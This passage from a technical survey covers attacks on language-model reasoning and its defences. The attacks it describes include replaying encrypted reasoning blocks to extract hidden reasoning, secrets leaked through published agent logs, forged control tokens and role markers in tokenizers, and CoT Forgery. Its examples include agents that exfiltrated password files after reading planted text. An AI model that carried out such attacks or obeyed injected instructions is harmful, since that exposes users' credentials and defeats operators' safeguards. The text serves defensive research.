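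Panfilov and colleagues had no original text to compare with, so they checked the length of the copies against the number of reasoning tokens the providers reported. Their summary of the work for the security company Snyk covers 120 programming problems per model. For each of the three providers, the median copy was the same length as the original, and 82% to 89% of copies were within 5% of the original's length. A copy of the right length could still contain the wrong words, but the copies also included working details that the official summaries left out.

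The method works on other people's blocks too. Developers often publish logs of their agents' sessions, either by accident or so that others can check their results. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 sessions from the code-sharing site GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and decoded the 315,320 reasoning blocks in them. They then used a language model to search the text and found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to services.

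Only 0.3% of blocks contained anything private, but 4.9% of sessions leaked at least one item because long sessions have many blocks. Some of the personal data was fictional, since one benchmark gives its agents an invented person with a passport and a payment card. Real users' sessions contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses.

Of the 704 items from real users' sessions, 640 also appeared in the readable part of the log, where anyone could have found them without decoding a block. The other 64 appeared only in the hidden reasoning. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier conversations, and others may have remained there after the user removed them from the readable text.

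Asking an agent to remove private details from a project could itself leak them, because the agent often listed those details in its reasoning so that it could find and replace them. In one case, GPT-5.2 Codex went through the API keys it had to delete before the user published the code. The user then published a log that still contained the keys in encrypted reasoning, which the researchers could read but the user could not.

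Panfilov and colleagues advise removing all reasoning blocks from a log before sharing it. For logs already shared, they advise assuming that anything the agent handled is no longer secret, which means replacing any passwords or API keys. Deleting a shared log does not help if someone has already copied it.

### What the providers changed

The researchers told the providers before publishing, and informed Microsoft and Hugging Face. Every provider acknowledged the report, and by August 2026 the same attacks no longer worked. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the main fix was to include session information in each block, so that the block works only in the conversation and with the model that produced it.

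Anthropic has published detailed rules, and they are less strict than that. Its newer models make up to two checks. A conversation check tests whether the system text, the tools and all the earlier messages are the same as when the model wrote the block. If they differ, the API returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that option. An account check tests whether the block came from the same account or a linked one, and silently drops it if it did not. Anthropic introduced them gradually:

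| Model | Conversation check | Account check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | All accounts | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | No |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and earlier models | No | No |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees most distillation-related abuse there. Its position has changed considerably since Green's report, and it now acknowledges that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a block. Anthropic presents the conversation check as a defence against distillation and does not mention planted instructions, but the check should help with those too, because an attacker can no longer insert a foreign block into somebody else's run. The attacker could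 still build an entire run and publish it, but the text that led to the harmful reasoning would have to stay in the log, where a reader or a monitor might notice it. The account check goes further, because the victim's model would never receive the attacker's reasoning.

Anthropic also limits which models can read each other's blocks, mostly so that reasoning can move to a stronger model but not to a weaker one. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can read blocks from many other models, but no other model can read theirs. These limits protect the strongest models' reasoning from the copying attack, but they do not protect those models from planted instructions, which moved from a weaker model to a stronger one in both demonstrations.

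Older blocks are therefore the main remaining uncertainty. According to Anthropic, blocks from Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those three lines still work in every Claude model. The account check does not cover these blocks, and those written before the fix contain no record of their user or session, so a newer model may have nothing to check them against. The researchers could not repeat their attacks on Anthropic's older models, so Anthropic must have some other protection for them, but its published rules do not explain it. The researchers propose that providers retire the old keys, which would make every block already in public logs unreadable but also stop customers from resuming old sessions.

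Anthropic also advises developers who delete a secret or an injected instruction from a conversation to delete every reasoning block after the point where it first appeared. The model may have repeated the deleted text in any of those blocks, and the developer can't read them to check. This advice applies to any provider.

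## Binding a reasoning block to its user, session and position

The replays worked because a block's authentication tag showed that the provider's model had written it, but didn't identify the user, the conversation or the block's position in that conversation. Panfilov and colleagues propose several repairs. The smallest change adds one field to each block, and the largest has the provider store all the reasoning.

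### The user

Every API request identifies the account that sent it, so the provider can write that account's identifier into a block's associated data and compare it with the sender's when the block comes back. The check needs no database, and it stops a stranger from using blocks found in a published log.

Anthropic nevertheless added the check on the preceding conversation first, with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and the account check second, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. That order fits its concern with distillation, since people who copy a model's reasoning can do it from the account that produced the blocks, which the account check would not prevent.

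The provider also has to decide what counts as one user. Anthropic uses the organisation on its own API, the AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, and the project on the Google-managed version. Accounts under the same parent organisation can share blocks. A narrow definition interferes with ordinary use. The user in *Codex App* had hit a rate limit and switched to a personal API key to keep working. Pasting the conversation into a new session lost detail, and the only other suggested workaround was to delete the reasoning from the stored session by hand.

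Binding a reasoning block to an account does not separate the users of a shared application. Everyone who talks to a company's chatbot reaches the API through the company's account, so a block from one person's conversation would pass the account check in another's. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a developer state which end customer each request is for, so that Anthropic can ban one customer without banning the whole company. A provider could also bind blocks to these profiles, but Anthropic's published rules bind them only to the account.

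### The session and the previous block

A hash function turns text of any length into a short value, and in practice nobody can find two texts that give the same one. Panfilov and colleagues propose putting a hash in each block that depends on the user, the session and the block before. Their formula uses a single symbol for a block's reasoning and for its hash. If Rₙ is the reasoning in block n and hₙ is the hash in that block's associated data, the formula becomes:

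hₙ₊₁ = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(hₙ ‖ Rₙ ‖ s₂) ‖ s₁)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and s₁ and s₂ are salts, which are extra values mixed into the hash. If the provider keeps the salts secret, a customer cannot test guesses about the reasoning by hashing them. The first block has no predecessor, so h₁ needs a fixed starting value. Including both hₙ and Rₙ is an interpretation, but it fits the researchers' remark that removing a block from the middle means recomputing every later hash. That would not be true if each hash covered only the previous block's text.

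Suppose account A has a session S with four blocks. When the blocks come back, the server decrypts them in order, recomputes each hash and compares it with the stored one.

| What someone does with the blocks | Check that catches it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends block 3 from account B | User | The block names account A |
| Puts block 3 in another session on account A | Session and previous block | Both values differ from those in the hash |
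| Swaps blocks 2 and 3 | Previous block | Block 3 now follows block 1 |
| Sends all four in order from account A, as session S, with a new final message | None | Every value is the same as before |

In the last case, an attacker replays the whole session in order and adds a new message, which could ask a weaker model to copy out the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that the chain does not prevent this, but argue that it makes the attack much harder because the attacker needs the whole session rather than a single block.

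That is true of a long agentic run but not of a question the model answers in one go, because the whole session is then a single block. Someone who wants to distil a model can ask it thousands of separate questions. Even in a long session, the attacker needs only the blocks up to the one of interest, since any sequence that starts at block 1 passes the check.

A stateless server has to read the session's identifier from the request, so a customer can get past the session check by copying the identifier along with the block. The check on the previous block would still reject a misplaced block 3. But block 1 has no predecessor, so it would pass at the start of any conversation on the same account.

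It is also unclear how much of the conversation the chain protects. The researchers say it binds the user's turns as well as the reasoning, but the formula contains only the reasoning. Implemented as written, the formula would let a customer rewrite every visible message between the blocks. Elsewhere they suggest hashing the exact prompt and the preceding conversation. This is closer to Anthropic's current conversation check, which covers the system text, the tools and every earlier message, so copying an identifier would not be enough to move a block.

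### Forks, summaries and changes of model

Developers change conversations for many legitimate reasons. They may fork one to try two approaches from the same point, switch to a cheaper model, or compact a long conversation by replacing older turns with a summary. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists other edits that now cause errors, such as rebuilding the list of tools or inserting a reminder for one turn and then removing it. Anthropic thinks compaction by the customer's own software is probably the most common reason developers have to change their code.

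Resending the same request does not help, because the stored history still contains the edit. The developer can remove the affected blocks or tell the API to drop them, but the model then continues without that reasoning and may use many more tokens. Anthropic advises developers to treat the history as append-only. It has also added ways to make common changes without editing earlier turns, including reminders that last for one turn and tools that can change mid-conversation. On accounts where the check is not yet compulsory, the API can report which blocks would have failed, so developers can find these edits before turning the check on.

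A hash chain works well with forks, because two different blocks can both follow block 2. The formula doesn't include the model, so switching models leaves the chain intact. Compaction is harder to support, because if a summary replaces blocks 1 and 2, the server can no longer check what came before block 3.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one. With L₁ to L₄ as the hashes of the four blocks, the provider computes:

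L₁₂ = H(L₁ ‖ L₂)

L₃₄ = H(L₃ ‖ L₄)

root = H(L₁₂ ‖ L₃₄)

After compaction, the server can check blocks 3 and 4 without blocks 1 and 2. It hashes blocks 3 and 4 to get L₃₄, combines that with the saved L₁₂, and compares the result with the saved root. A match shows that both blocks are unchanged and in their original positions. The tree can show that one surviving block came before another even if the blocks between them are gone. The customer can show that nothing is missing between two blocks only if they kept every block in between.

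Under the proposal, the provider would store the root. A hash is typically 32 bytes, so storing it takes far less space than storing the conversation, but the API would no longer be completely stateless. A provider could instead sign the root and let the customer keep it.

The tree does not authenticate the summary. If the customer's software writes it, the customer can put any text before a genuine block 3. Since September 2026, Anthropic has offered to write the summary itself and return it in a signed block, which the customer sends in place of the old messages. The reasoning in recent turns can then stay valid. This is better, but the signature shows only where the summary came from. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how a developer can replace the default summarising prompt, so a customer can still influence what the signed summary contains.

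### Accepting a block only once

Panfilov and colleagues also list a much stricter property, that the provider should never accept the same block twice, within a session or across sessions. This would prevent the in-order replay but also break most conversations, because the customer's software normally resends the entire history with every request.

In the four-block session, the software returns block 1 with the next request, blocks 1 and 2 with the one after, and so on. By the time it has returned block 4, it has sent ten blocks, six of them repeats. The rule would reject the conversation the second time block 1 appeared. It would also reject a request the software resent after a lost connection.

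To enforce the rule, the provider would have to keep a record of every block it had accepted, for as long as the block's key remained valid, and share it among all its servers. Each entry could be small, but one reason to give customers the blocks is to avoid keeping such a record.

A more practical rule is to accept a repeated block only if everything before it is unchanged. Anthropic's conversation check works this way and needs no record of earlier requests. It still allows the in-order replay, because an old conversation with a new message at the end looks just like an ordinary next turn.

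With a little more storage, a provider could keep one hash per session, marking the latest turn, and accept only requests that continue from that turn or exactly repeat the last request. Customers would have to explicitly request a fork from an earlier point. This goes beyond the researchers' proposal, and it would not stop someone from asking for the reasoning in the next turn. But it would make repeated attempts visible, since few customers need to fork the same conversation hundreds of times. The researchers recommend simpler monitoring that flags accounts that rapidly send identical blocks in different sessions or cause unusually many decryption errors.

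### Storing the reasoning on the server, or discarding it

A provider can store the reasoning on its server and return a random identifier instead of the block. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes this option, in which the customer's software sends only the new message and the identifier of the previous response. Strangers who find an identifier in a published log can't use it, as long as the server checks which account sent the request.

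Even when reasoning is stored on the server, a customer can continue the conversation and try to get the model to repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that server-side storage rules out replay and extraction altogether. Storage also makes the API more complicated and doesn't suit customers who need zero data retention. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer on OpenAI's forum complains that the API would not supply encrypted reasoning for a stored response, so the developer could no longer move a conversation between projects or resume it after 30 days.

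The provider could also delete the reasoning after each turn instead of storing or returning it. Recent Qwen models have a setting for this. Deletion leaves nothing to steal or replay, but the model must work out again anything it needs later, which is a serious drawback in a long task. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a compromise in which the API keeps reasoning from only the most recent turns (two in its example) and clears the rest. This could limit how long a planted instruction affects the model, but it does not protect published logs, because the customer's software may still hold the old blocks.

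### Restricting which models can read a block

Under model isolation, each model can read only its own blocks. This would make the in-order replay much less useful, because the attacker would have to persuade the strong model itself, rather than a weaker one, to reveal its reasoning. Anthropic's mostly one-way rules still allow instructions planted through a weak model to reach a strong one, and isolation would prevent this too.

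The drawback is clearest when one model takes over from another partway through a task. If a Claude model refuses a request and a permitted fallback model answers instead, the fallback cannot read the first model's reasoning. Anthropic limits this loss by dropping the unreadable blocks only for that request. They stay in the conversation, so the original model can read them again if the customer switches back.

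Isolation seems worth this drawback for the strongest models, whose reasoning is the most valuable to copy. It makes less sense between two models of similar strength and training, because an attacker gains little by moving a block from one to the other.

### Revocation and old keys

Revocation means refusing a block that was once valid. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers track and revoke individual blocks when they detect an attack. Anthropic can revoke by account. If an account is no longer in good standing, the API can leave out its blocks when another account sends them. This also applies to requests to Claude Opus 5, which runs neither the conversation check nor the account check, so at least some blocks must record their origin even on models that do not enforce it. As a side effect, an innocent customer who resumes a published run may lose the run's reasoning because Anthropic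 has banned the publisher.

Retiring the old key stops the server from decrypting blocks that were already public before the repairs. Using a new key only for new blocks would not help, because the server would still decrypt the old ones.

Panfilov and colleagues propose a limited period in which the provider accepts both old blocks and new, properly bound ones, so that customers can resume paused work. During that period, customers could submit old conversations, and the provider would return them with new blocks after confirming that the customer owned the original session.

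Confirming who owns a block could be difficult if the block doesn't identify its user, and a provider that keeps no data for a customer may have no other record. If the provider doesn't check ownership carefully, someone could download a stranger's log, submit it, and receive valid blocks bound to the wrong account. Some of OpenAI's blocks may be easier to handle, because the errors that Kankute and colleagues reported show that the server could already tell which organisation those blocks came from. Where there is no reliable evidence of ownership, it would be safer to discard the old reasoning, since the customer would still have the readable conversation.

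### What developers should accept and publish

*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* advises developers of chat applications to prevent users from inserting reasoning blocks into a conversation. The simplest way is to accept only plain text from the user's device and build the API request on the developer's server. That server should also store the history, including the reasoning blocks, and reject any reasoning field sent from the user's device. The provider's account check does not replace this precaution, because all the application's users share one account.

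Before publishing a log, developers should remove every encrypted field. Code that looks only for ordinary thinking blocks will miss the separate type that Anthropic uses for reasoning it has redacted for safety. The short progress updates that some Claude models write between tool calls also come with an encrypted copy of the full note. Exporting only approved, readable fields is safer than trying to find and delete every encrypted one.

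Panfilov and colleagues extend this advice to shared code repositories and team workspaces, even when someone has already cleaned the readable text. Readers lose little when the blocks are removed. Claude can continue from the end of a finished turn without the old reasoning, but it may not be able to resume from a log that stops in the middle of a tool call.

### The model still has to read it

Binding can't stop a model from repeating its reasoning, which the provider must decrypt before the model can use it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning only "semi-hidden" and warn users never to treat it as confidential storage. In the note-taking attack by Qu and colleagues, the model copied out its reasoning in the same conversation where it had written it, so all of these checks would have passed.

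Panfilov and colleagues recommend training models to refuse requests to transcribe their reasoning, even when the block is valid and the request looks harmless. They list this as future work.

Binding has the same limit against planted instructions. If a model adopts an instruction from a web page, it writes the resulting reasoning itself, in the right session and for the right user. The provider encrypts that reasoning like any other, and it passes every check on the next turn.

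## Keeping forged reasoning markers out of the input

A web page can contain the characters that mark the start or end of a model's reasoning. With many open-weight models, the tokenizer turns those characters into real control tokens, so whoever runs the model has to prevent this before the text reaches it. Encrypting and binding reasoning blocks does not prevent it, because those measures only protect reasoning that the model has already written.

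### How text becomes a control token

A tokenizer converts text into token IDs. Most of its vocabulary consists of words and word fragments, which it can combine to spell anything. Control tokens have reserved IDs. In the Qwen tokenizer listed in *How to understand the special tokens?*, a Hugging Face forum thread, token 151667 marks the start of the reasoning and 151668 marks the end. Each also has a written form, a short tag in angle brackets, so that developers can write message templates as ordinary text.

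The tokenizer first uses a separate table to find these written forms and replace each with its reserved ID, then splits the remaining text into ordinary tokens. It usually does this after the template has merged all the messages into one string, which no longer shows whether a tag came from the template or from untrusted input.

A guide hosted by Mintlify gives the example of a harmless line of code that prints Qwen's end-of-document marker. The line becomes eight ordinary tokens without the special-token table, but four tokens with it, including the real end-of-document token. Both versions look the same when converted back to text, so a reader could not tell from an ordinary log which one the model received.

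Qwen's sample code finds where the reasoning ends and the answer begins by searching the model's output for a marker, token 151668. If a document in the input contains the same token, the model may treat it as a real boundary.

Developers have known about this problem for years. Qwen's first tokenizer did not convert control tokens found in text, to prevent injection. An update, Qwen's *refactor tokenization and update readme*, turned that protection off by default, although Qwen's chat function kept it for message contents. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relayed AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison of the problem to SQL injection, in which a website runs text from a form as a database command. Willison pointed developers to the split_special_tokens setting, which makes the tokenizer spell out control tokens as ordinary text. According to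 Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the setting is off by default. Willison thought Hugging Face's standard function for building chats might be safer still, but wanted confirmation.

### What two audits found

The standard chat function does not reliably keep forged control tokens out of the input. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested 256 of the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub, excluding 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running custom code. They put the written forms of each model's control tokens into a user message, on their own, inside sentences and in several Unicode variants. All 256 tokenizers produced at least one reserved ID, and 99.6% also did so through the standard chat function.

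With split_special_tokens on, 56.6% still did. The setting affects only tokens the developer has registered as special, and 56.2% of the models have at least one unregistered control token. The most common omissions are the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The setting failed on 85% of the Qwen tokenizers and 72% of the DeepSeek ones, but on none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

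Developers may have a practical reason to leave reasoning markers off the list of special tokens. Software often drops special tokens when it converts a model's output to readable text. The *qwen3 reasoning parser* in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, looks for the markers in that text and couldn't separate the reasoning from the answer without them.

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song et al., 2026) reports a similar result from a separate audit, which found 67 tokenizer configurations among 400 popular chat models. Of these configurations, 33 had tool or reasoning markers that the setting did not cover, and 255 of the models used one of those 33. The paper also reports a test of vLLM with its default behaviour, in which all six markers tried reached the model as reserved tokens, from both user messages and tool results.

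### An encoder that cannot produce the markers

Yang and colleagues' fix uses one encoder for message content and a separate layer for the template. To make the content encoder, they copy the tokenizer, empty the table that links written forms to reserved IDs, and remove a step that adds sentence markers automatically. The copy splits ordinary text as before, but it also encodes a control token's written form as ordinary text. They call the method nameless tokenization because the control tokens keep their IDs but no longer have a written name that text can use to produce them.

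The template layer then builds the input:

1. It fills in the template with a placeholder where each message will go.
2. It finds the control tokens that the template itself wrote and replaces them with their reserved IDs.
3. It puts the messages back and runs everything between those IDs through the content encoder.

If C is the set of reserved IDs and E(t) is the set of IDs that the content encoder produces from a text t, then

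E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t

With nameless tokenization, the defender does not have to guess how an attacker will spell a marker. Yang and colleagues tried 16,415 altered control strings. Of these, 27.3% produced a reserved ID under standard encoding, 5.1% did with split_special_tokens, and none did with nameless tokenization.

Mistral's *Control Tokens* already describes tokens that exist only as IDs, which the software places directly around the encoded messages. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, the standard tokenizer for Ministral-3-8B converted typed markers into control tokens, so the design helps only if the software people actually run follows it.

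Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder and describe two mistakes. One is relying on split_special_tokens. The other is calling the tokenizer's splitting algorithm directly, which works on control strings but drops leading spaces and returns nothing for an emoji. They also found that emptying the table is not enough for Kimi-K2, an open-weight model that keeps five tool markers in its main vocabulary. Yang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover these markers because it is limited to IDs that only the table can produce. The encoder therefore has to exclude the markers' IDs whenever it chooses how to split a text.

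Neither fix requires retraining, and both have almost no effect on ordinary text. Nameless tokenization produced the same tokens as standard encoding on every attack-free prompt Yang and colleagues tried, and average accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for standard encoding. Zhan and colleagues' encoder changed no tokens in 562 ordinary tool outputs.

### One document under five encodings

Suppose someone asks a Qwen model to summarise a bug report that includes the sentence "The parser fails when END-THINK is missing." END-THINK stands in for the written form of the marker that closes the reasoning. The report is harmless, and the sentence is about the marker itself.

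| Encoding | What the model receives | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The sentence with the real token 151668 in the middle | The marker as text; the model may read it as the end of some reasoning |
| Deletion | "The parser fails when is missing." | The subject of the sentence |
| Masking | The sentence with a placeholder instead of the marker | Which marker the report means |
| Escaping | The sentence with the marker in look-alike characters | The exact spelling, so code copied from the summary may not work |
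| Nameless | The marker's own characters, as ordinary tokens | Nothing from the text, although the marker still looks like one |

Turning on split_special_tokens would give the same result as standard encoding, because this tokenizer doesn't register the marker as special.

To measure the loss, Yang and colleagues wrote 200 questions about blocks of text that contained the model's own control tokens. The model had to copy the block, name the first marker, count the markers or redact them. Accuracy was 2% with deletion, 23% with masking, 24% with escaping and 60% with nameless tokenization. Standard encoding scored only 9%, partly because a model that copies a marker may output the real token and end its own turn. Masking and escaping did slightly better than nameless tokenization at redaction, where the model doesn't need the exact characters.

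These texts were artificial, and the study does not estimate how often real documents contain control tokens. Such tokens are probably very rare in most applications. A coding agent that works on chat software would run into them much more often, and deleting them could break the code it is fixing.

### Effects on attacks

Yang and colleagues also attacked five open-weight models on 296 short tasks, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative. Each text ended with the same instruction to output a fixed code instead, and only the markers around that instruction varied. The table gives the average attack success rates.

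| What came with the instruction | Standard | Deletion | Masking | Escaping | Nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| A forged user turn | 99.9% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
| A forged system turn | 46.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 59.7% | 68.0% |
| A forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 23.8% | 7.4% |

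Nameless tokenization reduced the success rate of forged user turns by only 7 percentage points. Text that merely looked like a message boundary raised the success rate by about 30 points over the bare instruction. With a differently worded instruction, the reserved token IDs gave the attacker no advantage on average.

Deletion and masking look better against forged user turns because they also remove the marker's appearance. But misspelled markers get past both filters, and attacks that use them succeed 93% of the time. An attacker can also imitate the style of a model's reasoning without using markers.

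Nameless tokenization worked best against forged tool results, cutting the rate at which models followed them from 33.1% to 7.4%. Those rates average only two models, because the other three templates have no tool role. Nearly all of the drop comes from Qwen3.8-27B, where the rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%. Ministral-3-8B almost never followed a forged tool result under either encoding.

The average success rate of forged system turns rose from 46.9% to 68.0%, and on Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 26% to 91%. The other three defences also raised the average. Without real control tokens, the instruction stays in the user's message, which the model is about to answer, instead of sitting in a separate system message. The attacker gains little, since a forged user turn still works more often, but the result shows that a lossless encoding can make a particular attack stronger.

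None of these attacks used reasoning markers, so the best evidence on the markers' effect comes from the customer-database experiment by Illendula and colleagues. They put the same forged reasoning in the user's message with and without think tags. The tags raised the success rate from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The experiment does not show whether the reserved token or just the tag's appearance caused the increase.

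On Qwen3.8-27B, fewer attacks succeeded when the tags were deleted, but more leaks appeared only in the model's reasoning. The published percentages work out to about 18 such leaks per 1,000 attempts with tags and 33 without them. On GLM-5.3-Flash, deleting the tags reduced these leaks from about 19 to 11 per 1,000. An operator who removes tags should therefore still scan the reasoning for private data.

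### When the prompt also defends itself

Yang and colleagues repeated the attacks with an addition to the system text, which told the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instruction inside it. The results varied a great deal between models:

| Model | No markers | Misspelled markers | Forged user turn, standard | Forged user turn, nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
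| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 54.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 23.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 36.1% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

On Llama and Ministral, the warning stopped nearly every plain instruction but did almost nothing against a forged user turn. This is probably because real control tokens end the untrusted message and start what looks like a new request, so the warning no longer seems to apply. With nameless tokenization, the instruction stays inside the message that the warning covers. Nameless tokenization therefore matters most when the prompt has some other defence, because an attacker doesn't need to forge a boundary if the model would obey a plain instruction.

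The remaining 50% on Llama is high, and the misspelled markers do about as well. Neither the warning nor the encoding helped on gpt-oss-20b. With the warning, the rate for forged tool results on Qwen3.8-27B fell from 53.4% to 0.7%, a larger improvement than without it.

Nameless tokenization can also interfere with other defences. On a research model trained to represent instructions and data differently, it cut the success rate of forged user turns from 26% to 2% but raised the rate for forged system turns from 21% to 63%. Operators therefore need to test the combination of defences they plan to use.

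### The same characters as different tokens

Zhan and colleagues isolated the effect of reserved tokens in agents that read a poisoned tool result. The forged text closed the tool result, opened a system turn with the attacker's instruction and then started a new user turn. They encoded the same characters either with the reserved tokens or as ordinary text, and counted an attack as successful if the agent called the attacker's tool.

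Spelling out the markers adds 7 to 33 tokens, which might affect the model in itself. The researchers therefore ran a matched version that kept the reserved tokens but split ordinary words elsewhere to reach the same length. They define the identity gap as

Δ = success rate (matched) − success rate (spelled out)

The matched version's success rate was always within 1.7 points of the original attack's, so the extra tokens made almost no difference. These are the results for 400 attacks that tried to trigger a harmful action:

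| Model | Reserved tokens | Spelled out | Plain role labels | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58 points |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60 points |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 59 points |

The reserved tokens account for most of the attack's effect on three of the four models. On Llama and Seed-OSS, the spelled-out markers were less effective than plain labels such as "System:".

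Qwen3-8B is the exception, apparently because it used its reasoning to work out that the spelled-out text was meant to be a new message. Turning reasoning off cut the spelled-out attack's success rate from 75% to 36%, but made the version with reserved tokens slightly more effective.

A model looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token it reads. Zhan and colleagues changed only the vectors at the marker positions in two models. When they substituted the vector of a different reserved token, the attack stayed at or near full strength. They suggest that models learn to respond to reserved tokens this way during the later stages of training, when these tokens appear only at real message boundaries. They also compared three base models with versions trained to follow instructions, and in every pair the instruction-trained version favoured the reserved marker more.

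The difference between Zhan and colleagues' 58-point gaps and Yang and colleagues' 7-point gap may come from where the attack text was placed. Yang and colleagues put it in a user message, where a bare instruction already succeeded 62% of the time. Zhan and colleagues put it in a tool result, which agents have more reason to treat as information. The results agree if a forged boundary helps mainly when the model would otherwise be unlikely to follow the text around it. Yang and colleagues' tests with tool results and with the added warning also fit this explanation.

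The gap persisted in longer agent tasks. On Qwen3-8B it was 10 points, about the same as for single tool calls. On Qwen3-32B it was 7 points, down from 18 for single tool calls. When forgeries used only the tool markers that split_special_tokens misses, the gap on single tool calls was 9 to 20 points.

An adaptive attacker can regain most of the success that the encoder takes away. Zhan and colleagues tested more than a hundred alternative spellings per model, including ordinary tokens whose vectors resemble those of the reserved ones. The best spelling's success rate came within 2 to 12 points of the undefended attack's, and it reached 92% on Llama-3.1-8B. Nameless tokenization would have the same weakness, because it also has to let ordinary tokens through. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) reports that fake markers often fool models even when the tokenizer treats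 them as text.

### Escaping in prompt templates

Some applications change the markers before they reach the tokenizer, often by accident. For example, some developers build prompts with Handlebars, a program originally made to fill in web page templates. If a slot in the template has two braces around it, Handlebars escapes characters that have a meaning in HTML. With three braces, it inserts the text unchanged.

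Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, checked which chat markers survive escaping. Escaping rewrites angle brackets, so it broke every marker built from them. It left colons, square brackets and hash signs unchanged, so labels such as "Human:" and Markdown headings such as "### System" got through.

Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on four models, all of them now fairly old. On GPT-4o mini, escaping reduced successful hijacks from 68% to 54% overall. The rate fell from 56% to 12% for Llama 3-style markers but stayed at 100% for colon labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly everything with or without escaping. The markers reached these hosted models as ordinary text, so the trials measured only the effect of their appearance. Rashidi expects escaping to make a bigger difference where the tokenizer would convert the markers into special tokens.

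Qwen's reasoning markers use angle brackets, so HTML escaping should catch them, although Rashidi did not test reasoning markers. Escaping would also rewrite quotation marks and comparison signs in any code the model has to read. Rashidi recommends leaving escaping on but not relying on it. A more direct check is to put the model's own control strings in the untrusted field, build the complete prompt, and look for reserved token IDs that the template did not add. The check has to read the token IDs because the text looks the same whether a control string is encoded as a reserved token or as ordinary text.

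## Why models mistake reasoning-style text for their own thoughts

The tokenizer fixes stop a web page from producing a real reasoning marker, but the page's wording can still fool a model. Ye and colleagues argue in their ICML 2026 paper on role confusion that a model infers who is speaking mainly from how a text sounds, and only weakly from its label. A model therefore trusts outside text that sounds like its reasoning as much as it trusts its own reasoning.

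On this account, a model can resist an injected command in two ways. It may perceive that the command comes from a web page, which has no authority to give orders, or it may recognise the command as similar to attacks from its training. The first defence works whatever the attacker writes, but the second works only until somebody finds new wording. That limit would explain why models with near-perfect scores on fixed safety tests still fail against attackers who keep adapting.

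### Forged reasoning without markers

To find out which kind of resistance models have, Ye and colleagues designed an attack called CoT Forgery, which should work only if a model mistakes the source of a text. A second language model wrote a paragraph that imitated the style of the target's reasoning and concluded that an invented policy allowed the request. The researchers added this paragraph to the user's message and sent the message once, without adjusting it to the target's replies.

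One experiment tested forged reasoning with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models from 2025. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. With forged reasoning, the success rate averaged about 60% across the six models. It was above 80% on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% on three GPT-5 models. On models from three other developers, it was 74% to 92%.

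In another test, agents with command-line access had to summarise a Wikipedia page. Each of 100 pages came in two versions. One hid a command to send a file of passwords to an outside server, and the other hid the same command followed by forged reasoning. With the command alone, gpt-oss-20b tried to send the file on 26% of pages, and the other models tried on 0% to 2%. With the forged reasoning added, the rate was 56% to 70%, depending on the model.

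In one transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent noted in its own reasoning that it was not allowed to upload secrets, then followed the forged reasoning and uploaded them.

### Style and argument

The quality of the forged argument hardly mattered. Some forgeries justified the request with a plausible policy, and others with an absurd reason, such as the user wearing a green shirt or having a lucky coin. The absurd ones succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%. A model that evaluated the argument as a stranger's claim should have rejected the absurd reasons.

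The forgeries' success depended heavily on their style. Ye and colleagues had a language model reword each forgery in more normal language, keeping the argument but removing the clipped sentences and stock phrases of the target's reasoning. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

The researchers imitated models that hide their traces by collecting samples of reasoning that had accidentally appeared in visible answers. They found the styles of several model families similar enough to use one set of samples for most of them.

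### How a role probe works

These experiments measure only behavior, and a model might identify the source of a text correctly but comply anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore built role probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes for each token.

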